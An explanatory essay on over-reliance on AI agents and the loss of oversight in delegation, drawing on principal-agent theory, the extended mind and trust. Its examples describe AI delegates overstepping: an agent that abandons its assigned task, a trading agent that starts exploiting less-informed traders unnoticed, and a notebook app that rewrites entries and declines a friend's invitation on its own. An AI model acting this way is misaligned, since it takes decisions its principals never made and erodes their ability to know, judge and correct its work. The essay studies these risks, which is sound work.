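# Over-reliance on AI as delegated agency: how people lose track of what they have handed over

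## What it means to delegate work, and what over-reliance is

Delegation is giving someone or something else a task whose result one still wants, with some freedom over how to do it. A family delegates when they hire a nurse, and shareholders delegate when they appoint a manager. The person or body that wants the work done is the principal, and whoever or whatever does it is the delegate. Economists have long studied this relationship in principal–agent theory. They worry that the two may want different things and that the principal cannot watch everything the delegate does. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a paper on how to govern AI delegates, adopts the theory's terms and its finding that monitoring reduces the principal's losses but does not remove them.

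People now also delegate work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps towards a goal without an instruction for each one. Chai and Railton (2025) write in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, that such systems already pilot vehicles, make financial trades, regulate dangerous industrial processes, and analyse data to propose diagnoses. A person usually still sets the goal (a passenger names the destination, an engineer describes the program), and the system works out the steps.

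Delegated agency is the power to act that people have through tools, other people and institutions, and it is far greater than the power anyone has alone. In the simplest case, over-reliance means accepting a delegate's output when it is wrong. But people who delegate can also lose the ability to know what the delegate is doing, or to judge, change or stop it, even while the output is good.

### Tools, memory aids and delegates

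A carpenter using a hammer still makes every choice about the nail. A shopping list does a little more, since it holds part of a mental task outside the head, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. The shopper is still in charge of the whole task, having written the list, and can read all of it and decide in the shop that the leeks look poor. An accountant, by contrast, is a delegate because she is free to make choices for her client. She decides whether a new roof counts as a repair or an improvement and whether to claim for it this year or next, and her client may never learn that there was anything to decide.

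There is no sharp line between using a tool and delegating work. A satellite navigator chooses the route, but the driver sees each turn and can ignore it, so the delegation is slight. Chai and Railton treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree: representing its surroundings, pursuing goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning and monitoring itself, learning, and doing all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these capacities. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room and starts up when dust gathers has them to a low degree, and a driverless taxi has them to a much higher one. The taxi needs them because no rider could specify every action in advance, and in an emergency there is no time to ask. The same chatbot can be used as a calculator to add up a column of figures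 or be delegated the job of keeping the accounts.

Suppose the volunteer treasurer of a small charity used to spend two evenings a month on a spreadsheet and now delegates the work to an AI agent. The agent reads the charity's bank account, sorts each transaction under a heading, pays the routine bills, writes to people who owe receipts, and drafts a quarterly report for the board of trustees. Most of this is dull work with one right answer, but some of it requires judgment. If a donor sends £500 with the note "for the garden", the agent has to decide whether this is a restricted gift, which the charity may spend only on the donor's purpose, or a general one with a friendly message. When the treasurer used the spreadsheet, she made such decisions herself.

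### How work passes to a delegate

Much of the standard vocabulary comes from Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi, two cognitive scientists in Rome who in the 1990s wanted a theory of how software agents and people could work together. On their account, a principal delegates by building someone else's action into her own plan. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* defines weak delegation as exploiting something the other will do anyway. The principal wants the result, believes that the other can and will produce it in time, and prefers to get it that way, so she does not do it herself. The other need not know. Strict delegation rests on an explicit agreement in which the delegate knows of the reliance, accepts the task and commits to it, and each side knows that the other knows. Mild delegation lies between the two. The principal does something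 to bring about the delegate's action, but without an agreement.

In a talk called *Delegation and mental states*, Troquard, Castelfranchi and colleagues illustrate part of this range with an example. Gabriela may merely expect her flatmate to clean the bathroom, or she may make her do it. A paper of the same name, by Lorini, Troquard and colleagues (2007), puts the contrast into formal logic. In passive delegation, the principal thinks it possible that the delegate will act whatever she herself does now. In active delegation, she believes that the delegate will not act unless she intervenes. The paper proves that active delegation entails that the principal intends the delegate to do the job, and that passive delegation rules out this intention.

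The treasurer delegated the sorting of transactions strictly, or as near to strictly as one can with software, by writing instructions. She also assumes that the agent would notice if a supplier billed the charity twice, though she never asked it to check for that. She has delegated this check weakly, and she can't remember handing it over because she never explicitly did.

How closely the principal specifies the task also matters. "Move £40 from the savings account to the current account" is closed delegation, in which the delegate only executes. "Keep the books in order" is open delegation, in which the delegate must also find a plan and often choose between plans. Principals have good reasons to delegate openly. They may lack the skill or want to save time, but Falcone and Castelfranchi put most weight on ignorance of circumstances, since some of what the job requires can only be known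 while doing it. They also note that when the delegate ignores the rest of the principal's plan and the principal ignores how the delegate carries out its part, the two can complete a plan that nobody knows in full. They rightly count this as a source of flexibility, but it also lets a principal lose track of the work without anyone having made a mistake.

A capable delegate may depart from the request because it is trying to help. If the treasurer tells the agent to record the garden donation under "general income", literal help is doing exactly that. Overhelp is also sending a thank-you letter. Critical help is filing the gift under "restricted funds" instead, because that gives her the accurate books she wants. In what Falcone and Castelfranchi call hyper-critical help, the delegate drops the task in favour of an interest the principal had not considered, for instance by returning the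 money because a garden would cost more to maintain than the gift is worth. They see a trade-off with no clean solution. The more intelligent and independent the delegate, the more likely it is to produce something other than what the principal expected.

Checking the work is also a task, and it can be delegated like any other. The treasurer can check the books herself, pay an outside examiner, tell the agent to check its own work, or skip the check. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that this choice is often implicit. People may therefore leave the accounts unchecked without deciding to, even if they would never have chosen to do so deliberately.

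### Acting through others

The psychologist Albert Bandura looked at delegation from the principal's side. He used the term "proxy agency" for getting others to act on one's behalf, which people do when they lack the means, knowledge or wish to do something themselves. Bandura thought it indispensable, since nobody has time to master every part of life. He also saw that people hand over things they could do perfectly well, to avoid the effort and responsibility. Their own competence then stops growing, and their security comes to depend on somebody else's competence and goodwill.

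Whether the responsibility really goes away is doubtful. An old legal maxim, *qui facit per alium facit per se*, holds that whoever acts through another has acted himself. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, adopt it as an axiom. If S(x, A) means that x is responsible for bringing about A, the axiom is

S(x, S(y, A)) → S(x, A)

so that anyone responsible for another's being responsible for A is responsible for A too. A companion rule gives S(x, S(y, A)) → S(y, A). Responsibility on this picture does not move from principal to delegate. Both now have it. The axiom is contested, and Norman and Reed note that at least one rival logic of action cannot accept it. Organisations, besides, do pass duties on. In what Castelfranchi (2009), in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, calls the institutional notion of delegation, the principal also empowers the delegate and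 transfers resources and some of the duty. The treasurer can give her agent the first two, in the form of a bank login. It is hard to see what it would mean for the agent to take on her duty to the trustees.

Some critics see this as a reason to distrust the word "agent". In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and lately to software, rather than a property a model has more or less of. The attribution is convenient for companies that want the software to be blamed for bad outcomes. This view conflicts directly with Chai and Railton's seven scales. It is less of a problem for the idea of delegation, which requires only that the principal leave some choices open and that something else settle them. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's basic form of delegation, the delegate doesn't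 need to have a mind.

### Which tasks are safe to hand over

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed recent framework. It defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does which task, which also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, specifies roles and boundaries, makes the intent clear, and sets up ways for the parties to trust each other. This describes delegation done well. The treasurer who clicked through a set-up screen also delegated, but did very little of what the definition requires.

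Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that bear on how to delegate it, including its complexity, its cost, how much depends on it, its verifiability and its reversibility. Verifiability is how difficult and expensive it is to check the outcome. Mathematical proofs and formally verified code rank high, and a principal can accept these from a delegate she does not trust at all, because she can rely on the check instead. Open-ended research ranks low, and requires either a highly trusted delegate or laborious oversight. Reversibility is the degree to which one can undo the effects of a task. For example, one can undo drafting an email or flagging a database entry, but not sending the email or deleting the database. Under their framework, irreversible tasks require tighter limits on the delegate's authority and clearer lines of liability.

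Being easy to check and being easy to undo are separate properties, as the charity's books show. Matching the ledger to the bank balance is easy to check and easy to redo, while paying a bill is easy to check but hard to undo. Whether the donor meant "for the garden" as a condition is hard to check without asking the donor, but the entry can be corrected until somebody spends the money. Tomašev and colleagues concede that for high-stakes work, the cost of monitoring an AI delegate may make a human delegate cheaper. Even when a task is easy to check, a given principal may not know how to check it or may not bother.

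### Over-reliance and what it is not

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that over-reliance is commonly defined as adopting a system's output when that output is wrong, or delegating to a system when one should not. Over-reliance is a behaviour, regardless of what the person feels. The paper gives the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with security holes, though she has the expertise to know better. The opposite failure, under-reliance, is rejecting or never seeking help that would have been good.

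Measuring over-reliance takes some care because the obvious totals are misleading. For example, an AI might be right in 90 of 100 cases, and a user might accept 88 of the 90 right answers and 8 of the 10 wrong ones.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| AI is wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

If an AI gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a user accepts 88 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones, the 96% acceptance rate could be misread as the share of answers that were right. The user dealt correctly with 90 cases, accepting 88 right answers and rejecting 2 wrong ones. But checking could only catch an error in the ten cases where the AI was wrong, and the user accepted eight of those, an over-reliance rate of 80%. Someone who accepted all 100 answers unread would also have dealt correctly with 90, so the overall score is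 the same as it would be with no checking. A more accurate AI makes the problem worse. If it were right 99 times in 100, someone who never checked would score 99%, with an over-reliance rate of 100% on the single error.

A high rate does not prove that the user was foolish, because checking takes time. Suppose an answer is wrong with probability p, an undetected error does damage worth L, and a check that would catch it takes time worth c. Checking is then worthwhile only when p × L is greater than c. With an AI that errs one time in ten, a check is worthwhile if the time it takes is worth less than a tenth of the possible damage. The treasurer is right to check a £2,000 payment carefully and approve a £5 one for envelopes unchecked, even if the £5 payment turns out to be a mistake. The definition therefore contains two tests that can give different results: whether, in hindsight, she accepted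 something wrong, and whether she relied on the delegate more than its reliability warranted, given what was at stake. The second is the better guide for deciding how to work, but experiments mostly report the first because it is easier to count.

People usually rely on something because they trust it. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) call trust the mental counterpart of delegation and break it down into beliefs. When the delegate has intentions of its own, they calculate the degree of trust by multiplying four numbers between 0 and 1: the principal's confidence that the delegate has the opportunity to do the task, is able to do it, intends to do it, and will persist. Confidence of 0.9 on each gives 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so several small doubts can produce a large one. The multiplication assumes that the four are independent, which they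 often are not. Trust comes in degrees, but delegating is a yes-or-no decision that also depends on how much risk the principal will accept, so reliance may not match trust. For example, a tired treasurer may approve a report she half doubts, and a careful one may spot-check an agent she thinks excellent. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has described a further attitude, unquestioning trust, in which a person relies on something and no longer asks whether it will work.

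Dependence means being unable to do without the delegate, and it need not involve any error. Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish strong dependence, where the principal needs the other, from weak dependence, where relying on the other is merely the better option. The charity depends strongly on its bank, and no one would criticise it for that. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgement in a single instance, from overdependence, a lasting habit of letting the system's processes replace one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. A treasurer who can no longer keep the books by hand but catches every mistake the agent makes is dependent without over-relying. Her successor, who has kept books for thirty years and once copies a wrong figure from a chatbot, over-relies on it despite being able to do the work alone.

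Deskilling is losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a tool or delegate does the work. Over-reliance and overdependence can both lead to it. Ibrahim and colleagues accept slower mental arithmetic as a minor loss, because calculators are very reliable and replace one narrow skill. They worry more about language models, which err more often and affect writing, reasoning and judgement all at once. Their argument is based on what the skills are for, and how much people actually lose is an empirical question. So is how often people adopt an AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny, which some psychologists call cognitive surrender. Unlike in offloading, the person no longer stays in charge of the whole task.

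### Four capacities a principal can keep or lose

A principal has a stake in accuracy, but she may also want to keep four abilities: to know what she has handed over, to evaluate it, to redirect it, and to take it back. These tend to decline together, though she can lose any one of them and keep the others.

People can lose track of what they have delegated while they are still able to judge and change it. Suppose the treasurer's agent has begun to decide which gifts are restricted, because it had to record each donation under a heading. She could check those decisions in a minute, change the rule, or make the decisions herself, but she doesn't know they are being made. This can happen even if she was careful at the start. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* argues that an AI delegate, unlike the party to an ordinary contract, is not fixed at the moment of delegation, so a list of its tasks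 that was accurate in January may be out of date by June.

In another charity, the treasurer knows exactly what the agent does, including preparing the year-end accounts. She can tell it to lay them out differently, and she could pass the whole job to a professional next week. But she cannot judge whether the accounts are right, because she has never studied the reporting standard they follow.

Or she can see that they are wrong but cannot get them changed. The agent files the hire of the church hall under "fundraising". She corrects it, but next month the entry is back where it was, because the software's maker fixed the categories and offers no setting for them. She can no longer redirect the agent, but she still knows what it does, can evaluate it, and could cancel the subscription and return to her spreadsheet.

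The last case is the most comfortable for the treasurer. The agent does what she wants, she reviews its work competently, and it follows her corrections. But the volunteer who used to help with the books has moved away, three years of records are in a format that only this product can read, and her two free evenings a month have filled up with other things. She could not take the work back if she had to, and nothing in an ordinary month would alert her to this.

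In all four charities the treasurer still signs the accounts. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI support for managers' decisions, a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority while the manager keeps the right to sign off. The trustees can therefore tell from the treasurer's signature who is answerable for the accounts, but not which of the four capacities she still has.

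## How a tool becomes part of the person who uses it

A principal can lose track of what she has handed over because the tool works so well that she stops thinking of it as separate from her, much as someone who has worn glasses for years rarely notices them. Two philosophical accounts help explain this, one of when an object counts as part of a person's mind and the other of what it means to trust an object. In both, it matters a great deal that the person no longer checks the object, so together they suggest that the most useful tools are also the hardest to supervise.

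### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind*, a philosophy paper by Clark and Chalmers (1998), starts with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. A player can rotate a shape 90 degrees in her head in about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button to rotate it on the screen in about 300. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers conclude that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should still call it thinking when part of it happens on a screen.

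Clark and Chalmers then make the same claim about beliefs. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears of the exhibition, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. They argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have had a different belief and walked to a different place, even if everything inside his head were the same.

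They do not think that everything a person can look up is part of her mind. Otto's case is a clear one because it has four features:

- Constant availability: the notebook is always there, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- Easy access: he can get at the information without difficulty.
- Automatic endorsement: when he looks something up, he accepts it at once.
- Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

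Clark and Chalmers call the first three conditions crucial. They are unsure about past endorsement, since a person might acquire a belief without consciously accepting it, for instance through subliminal perception. Availability doesn't have to be constant, since Otto showers without his notebook and Inga can't consult her memory while she sleeps. Longer interruptions are more serious, and New Scientist reports Clark's concern that people who extend their minds into online services are exposed to power cuts and cyberattacks.

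Critics such as Fred Adams, Kenneth Aizawa and Robert Rupert have long disputed the inference that something connected to a mind is therefore part of it. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that some practical questions can be answered without settling this dispute. Even if a system only supports a person's reasoning from outside, anyone who disrupts it owes that person a justification. Similarly, whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind or only supports it, he would lose his way without it, and he accepts what he reads there without checking.

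### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* starts from the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between relying and trusting. If you leave for class whenever a colleague walks past your door, you rely on her, but you have no complaint if one day she takes another route. If she has promised to knock and doesn't, you may feel betrayed. Most philosophers since Baier have concluded that we can trust only people and groups of people, since a rope cannot make a promise or wish anyone well. Nguyen replies that people speak naturally of trusting ropes and ladders, and that earthquake survivors describe feeling betrayed by the ground.

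Nguyen defines trusting something to do a job as a settled attitude of not questioning whether it will do it. A climber who trusts a rope to hold a fall is disposed both to accept immediately that it will hold and to deflect questions about whether to accept this. Most people trust pavement in this way. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, they rely on the ground just as much but don't trust it, so they test each step.

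A beginning climber may know that modern ropes almost never break and still be unable to stop worrying about hers. Nguyen describes a training method from the climber Arno Ilgner, in which she climbs a little above her last anchor and jumps off repeatedly until it bores her, then does the same from higher up. She already had good reasons to rely on the rope, but after the training she no longer wonders whether it will hold and can give her whole attention to the rock. Nguyen relies on his phone calendar in the same way, without questioning it. If it shows a meeting, he goes, and if it shows nothing, he assumes he is free. In the Prindle Institute podcast interview *Thinking about Trust with C. Thi Nguyen*, he adds that he trusts the calendar more than his own memory.

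To explain how an object can betray someone, Nguyen compares it with a part of the body. People feel betrayed by a shaking hand or a failing memory, even though no promise was broken, because these are part of how they function. A collapsing bookshelf is merely annoying, but a computer mouse that starts moving by itself is disturbing because it had worked almost as part of the hand. Nguyen's account can be right even if Clark and Chalmers are wrong, since it does not require the mouse to be literally part of anyone's mind.

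Nguyen also argues that nobody could live without this kind of trust. People have limited attention, and anyone who questioned every step, memory and calendar entry would get nothing done. After another driver lost control and hit him head-on, he relied on other drivers as much as before and judged their goodwill no differently, but he could not stop thinking about them with suspicion. Trust saves time by removing checks, which also lets mistakes through, so he does not conclude that people should trust freely. He calls people technologically gullible if they build each new device into their lives without considering what it will change.

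### Whether good tools escape supervision

Neither account contains the following argument in so many words, but it is easy to build from the two of them:

1. A thing extends a person's agency only when she stops checking it.
2. What she stops checking, she ceases to monitor.
3. So the things that extend her agency best are the ones she is least able to supervise.

If this is right, over-reliance is a normal drawback of having good tools, and teaching people to be more careful with a tool makes it less of an extension of themselves.

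The condition of automatic endorsement gives some support to the claim that a tool extends the mind only once its user stops checking it. According to *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, Clark once held that even Google on a phone does not extend the mind, because people assess what it finds. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. It identifies automatic endorsement as the main way teams of people and AI fail. A model used well is therefore "consulted, not extended", since its user does not endorse its answers automatically.

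Other accounts give trust a smaller role. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Richard Heersmink, who holds that a tool can be more or less integrated with its user along several dimensions. These include trust, how much information passes between the two, how long the connection lasts, how far the tool is personalised, and how much it changes the user's thinking. A mathematician who checks every line of her working still relies on the paper to hold part of the proof. If extending agency just means being able to do more, a tool can extend it even while the user keeps checking it, as a rope does for a nervous beginner who could not safely climb a cliff without it.

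A tool becomes an effortless part of how someone functions to the extent that she stops questioning each thing it does. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adopts the looser idea of an "AI extender", from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, which does not require the user to accept the tool's output automatically. A lawyer who reads every clause of an AI-drafted contract is extended in this sense. She is slower than a colleague who signs without reading, but most clients would rather hire her.

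Whether people cease to monitor what they stop checking depends on what monitoring means. If it means examining each output, the claim is true by definition, but if it also includes being ready to notice that something is wrong, the claim is often false. Nguyen insists that a strong enough reason can overcome the unquestioning attitude. Someone who trusts a friend about films can doubt one remark about the casting of *Late Spring* and still trust him about the rest. Trust can also rest on earlier checking, as it does for a climber who has read the safety tests and taken a few hundred practice falls.

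Skilled people often monitor their tools without deliberating. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, borrow Martin Heidegger's idea that people stop noticing a tool while it works and notice it again when it malfunctions. On their account, using a tool skilfully includes managing this shift in attention. A radiologist running an MRI scan doesn't keep asking whether the machine is reliable, but if the patient stops holding their breath, she pauses the scan.

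A person can even watch and trust at the same time. Gordon (2022), in *When Monitoring Facilitates Trust*, names Nguyen among the philosophers who think that monitoring excludes trust. She imagines that you give a job to a very reliable relative and then happen to be where you can't avoid seeing them do it. If you watch without suspicion, your trust is unharmed. She also discusses couples recovering from an affair, for whom evidence that the affair is over may allow trust to return. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, sees such cases as a problem for definitions like Nguyen's, because the person seems to trust while still questioning.

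Nguyen has a partial answer, since he presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust among others. He also accepts that people can ask general questions about something they trust. A scientist who studies the failures of human memory can wonder how reliable her own is and still not doubt what she had for breakfast. In the same way, the charity treasurer could check a sample of her agent's entries on the first of each month and use the agent without questioning it on the other days.

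Relaxed monitoring only works if users can notice when something is wrong, however. A damaged shovel looks and feels wrong, and radiologists learn the known ways in which a scanner fails. Buijsman and colleagues argue that most AI systems give no comparable signals. Users usually see only an output and perhaps a confidence score, and small changes to an input can make a system wildly wrong while it reports high confidence. A user then has no cue to stop using the system and examine it, and her sense that all is well is weak evidence that it is. Buijsman and colleagues propose adding warnings, for example when an input is unlike the training data, though they acknowledge that evidence for the benefit is still lacking. Until such warnings exist and work, people who stop checking an AI system mostly stop monitoring it too, whereas people who stop checking a rope or a scanner still monitor it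 as they use it.

Even then, the argument's conclusion does not quite follow. A climber who hasn't thought about her rope for months can still check it by running it through her fingers, so she has stopped supervising it without losing the ability to. People lose that ability when a thing is too complex to inspect, or when it changes after they have inspected it. Nguyen gives the example of Google Search, which engineers build from modules that rely on other modules, and which they constantly revise. Part of a person's outsourced agency can therefore change without her knowing. A rope also changes with age and use, but climbers know this and look for it. The argument is therefore wrong about extensions in general, but it describes a real risk with tools, including many AI agents, that are complicated, that others can alter, and that fail without any sign.

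*Doom Researching* (2026), a paper on repetitive information-seeking with AI, reports that Clark (2025) has replied to worries about generative AI by arguing that such systems can in principle be part of an extended mind, provided people practise "extended cognitive hygiene". This means critical habits that keep the thinking they hand over from damaging the thinking they do themselves. On this view, people should be as discerning about what they let AI do for them as about what they let into their own minds. The paper's own examples show what the choice might involve. A researcher keeps the intellectual judgement when an AI converts a unit, but not when it decides which questions matter.

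This is a good reply to the argument because it asks a person to be careful when she decides what to trust and for which tasks, and lets her use the tool freely afterwards. It works best when the tool doesn't change after she has decided. If the maker replaces the model every few months, her decision may no longer be sound, and she has to make it again. She can do so without doubting every answer, as the memory scientist shows, but she needs to know that the model has changed.

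### Whether an AI agent is an extension at all

Clark and Chalmers thought that other people, as well as objects, could be part of a person's extended mind. They thought that one partner in an unusually interdependent couple could hold beliefs for the other, and that a person's beliefs might be embodied in her secretary or her accountant. An accountant in that role stores her client's beliefs as a notebook would, but better. She is also a delegate who makes decisions, such as whether a new roof counts as a repair, on questions about which her client may have no beliefs to store.

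Some designers describe AI agents as extensions of their users. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) proposes a personal "avatar" that builds a model of its user's identity, preferences and values, and sends out clones to work and socialize for her. The clones share this model and act on her implicit intentions. On this view, the agent's actions are the user's own, and she can act in more places than she could reach alone.

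People who live with such software can experience it differently. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) studied users who had configured their own AI companions. One woman's companion woke on a schedule and could use tools. She had once mentioned that she regretted not attending a particular school, but hadn't asked the companion to do anything about it. After a scheduled waking, it searched the school's website. She knew how the waking worked, but saw the companion's choice of what to do next as separate from it. Others also understood the mechanisms they had set up and still felt they were dealing with someone else. Companions encourage this feeling more than bookkeeping software does, so the result may not apply to bookkeeping software.

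An AI agent can feel like part of its user without being so, and it is more useful to ask who makes the choices. Otto's notebook records a decision he has already made, whereas an AI agent decides matters that he left open and might have decided differently. By this test the agent is separate from him, even if it has no mind and even if it was trained only on his past decisions. Nguyen suggests that farmers feel disappointed but not betrayed by bad weather because the weather is so plainly independent of them that they never try to make it part of themselves. An AI agent can also act independently of its user, while seeming to do just what the user would have done.

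An anonymous draft, *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, illustrates this worry with an investor whose trading agent has learned from three years of her transactions. Its trades look like hers, and she approves them all. Under pressure from competitors, the agent begins to exploit less-informed traders. She may be able to see these trades, but they look like her own good strategy, so she sees no reason to stop them. The draft presents a theory with predictions but no experimental results of its own. If the theory is correct, showing users more of what their agents do will not be enough, because users also need a reason to look at those actions as somebody else's work.

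### A notebook that rewrites itself, and one that acts

Otto could lose something even if he reaches the museum. Buijsman and colleagues divide autonomy, or self-government, into competence and authenticity. Competence is having the abilities that practical reasoning needs, such as memory, planning and self-control. Authenticity is acting on one's own values. They add that, because values change, a person must at least be able to notice a change in hers, so that she can judge whether it fits who she is. They do not regard every loss as harmful. A programmer who writes less code unaided may be no worse off if she achieves more of what she wants with help.

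Otto's paper notebook makes up for his failing memory, and the wish to see the exhibition is his own. Suppose he replaces the notebook with an app that rewrites its own entries. When the museum moves, the app corrects the address, and Otto arrives at the right building. The app is always with him, it is easy to use, and he accepts its entries at once. But he never approved the new address, so past endorsement is missing. That is the only condition that distinguishes the app from the paper notebook, and the one Clark and Chalmers were readiest to give up. They asked whether Otto would believe information that somebody had planted in his notebook, and gave no categorical answer. The question would rarely arise with a paper notebook, but it arises every day with the app.

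According to *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny once objected that Otto's notebook is too open to accident and sabotage to be part of his mind, though he later softened this view. Clark and Chalmers had pointed out that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain too. That is a fair reply for a paper notebook, but a weaker one for tools that are routinely altered, because surgeons don't routinely alter people's memories. Even with a better memory, Otto might not notice a change to his notes. New Scientist describes a 2019 University of Waterloo study in which volunteers typed out lists of words to help them remember. When the researchers secretly added a word to a list, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along.

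Otto's competence now depends on whether the app's changes are right, and he can check them only against the app itself. Correcting an address doesn't affect his aims, but other edits can. Suppose he once wrote "Don't lend Karl money again", and the app, while shortening old entries, turns this into "Karl sometimes needs money". Otto reads it, takes it as his own considered view, and lends Karl £200. He has no reason to ask whether he has changed his mind about Karl, because he has no sign that anything changed.

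Something similar happens to people with healthy memories. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society with help from a language model biased to one side. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards the model's side. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing views, and 30% when it did not. Otto would be more likely to notice a change if the app kept each old entry, with its date, beside the new one, though he would then have more to read.

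In the last version, the notebook also manages Otto's appointments. When he mentions that he would like to see the exhibition, it buys a ticket for Thursday, orders a taxi, and declines lunch with his friend Ruth because the times clash. The notebook has become a delegate, and automatic endorsement no longer applies because Otto doesn't look up entries and so has no chance to accept or reject them.

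Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so a notebook that gets him to the museum on the right day greatly increases what he can do. But he can't judge the arrangement properly, because nobody has told him that the museum visit replaced lunch with his friend Ruth. Putting an exhibition ahead of a friend is also a decision about what he cares about. If this happens often enough, Ruth will stop inviting him, and Otto may come to think of himself as a man who prefers museums to company.

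One could argue that Otto's choices are still authentic because the notebook is now part of him, so its choices are his. *AI as IA* (2025) considers this argument for Theodore, a man who relies on an AI advisor for ethical reasoning. Applied to Otto, it would make all the notebook's choices authentic, even those he would reject if he heard of them. The paper notes that a "Socratic" advisor, which prompts its user to work out his own view, arguably avoids this problem. Otto's notebook could do the same by asking him, before it answers Ruth, whether he would rather have lunch or see the exhibition on Thursday. It could still buy the ticket and order the taxi without asking.

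## Cars: using a machine without understanding it

Otto's notebook became hard to supervise once it determined where he went. With a car, the driver normally makes that decision. Most drivers could not explain what a gearbox does, and being able to explain it would not help them get where they are going. They turn the wheel, watch the road, and notice within seconds if the car is heading somewhere they did not intend.

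Knowing how a machine works is different from knowing where it is going. A mechanic asleep in the back of a taxi understands the engine but doesn't know where she is. When people complain that nobody understands how AI systems work, they are mostly talking about the mechanism. But drivers who know nothing about engines can still fully control where they go, as long as the controls respond reliably and they can easily see the results.

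### Borgmann's device paradigm

The philosopher Albert Borgmann thought that hidden machinery was typical of modern life. He defined a device as something that supplies a good, such as warmth, and hides the machinery that produces it. He called this pattern the device paradigm and set it out in *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), his best-known book according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)*.

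Borgmann's standard example is heating. A fireplace needs someone to fetch wood, lay the fire and tend it, whereas central heating only needs someone to touch a thermostat. He thought this was a change in kind, because the people in the house no longer see or take part in what keeps them warm. In his view, people miss this change when they see the wood stove, the coal-fired boiler and the gas furnace as simply better and better ways to do one job, a common view he describes in *The difference between things and devices* (Humanum Review). Hiding the machinery is part of the convenience, because machinery in plain sight would demand attention and skill, and people buy the device to avoid both.

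*A Typology of Human-Technology Relations*, an essay that applies Borgmann's ideas to AI, notes that the same car can be a device to one person and something else to another. An enthusiast who restores old hot rods knows what every part does, so the speed he enjoys is the result of his own work, while most drivers get the speed without doing that work. A NASCAR driver may also know nothing about the engine, yet few people control a car better. Hidden machinery therefore doesn't always mean a loss of control, even if Borgmann was right that the two often occur together. His complaint was chiefly about how people live, and it would still apply to a heating system that never failed and always responded to its controls.

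### When the car needs repair

The driver's ignorance of the mechanism starts to matter when the car breaks down, because she has to delegate the repair and usually can't tell whether the mechanic did it well. A buyer can judge a shirt in the shop and a meal after eating it, but a repaired car may start again and leave its owner unsure whether it needed the new starter motor on the bill or only a tightened cable. Economists call such a service a credence good. According to *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the category in 1973, with repairs as a typical example.

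A mechanic can go wrong, or cheat, in three ways. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) illustrates them with a leaking cooler. The mechanic can change only the gasket when the cooler needs replacing, replace the whole cooler when a gasket would have been enough, or fit a gasket and charge for a cooler.

The economist Henry Schneider tested how often this happens by taking a car with known faults to garages. The faults were a loose battery cable, low coolant and a missing tail-light (Schneider, 2012, *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*). *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) reports that he made 91 undercover visits, and each time asked the mechanic to inspect the whole car, recommend repairs and estimate the price. On some visits he posed as a one-time customer about to leave town, with moving boxes visible in the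 back of the car. On others he gave a home address nearby and said he was looking for a regular mechanic.

In Schneider's study, mechanics missed at least one of the faults in about 80% of cases and made unnecessary repairs in about 30%. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that more than half of the repairs in the same study were unnecessary. The two figures may be compatible, since the first is a share of visits and the second a share of repairs. Managerial Econ's *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012) gives a breakdown for 40 garages. Schneider told each garage that the car sometimes failed to start, which pointed to the battery cable, and 27 found that fault. Only 11 mentioned the low coolant, which can ruin an engine. Ten recommended expensive work that the car plainly didn't need, such as a new starter motor or battery.

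These results suggest carelessness as much as greed, since even a dishonest mechanic earns nothing by overlooking low coolant. The experiment can't show which mechanics were cheating and which were merely bad at diagnosis, and the owner, who pays in both cases, can't tell either.

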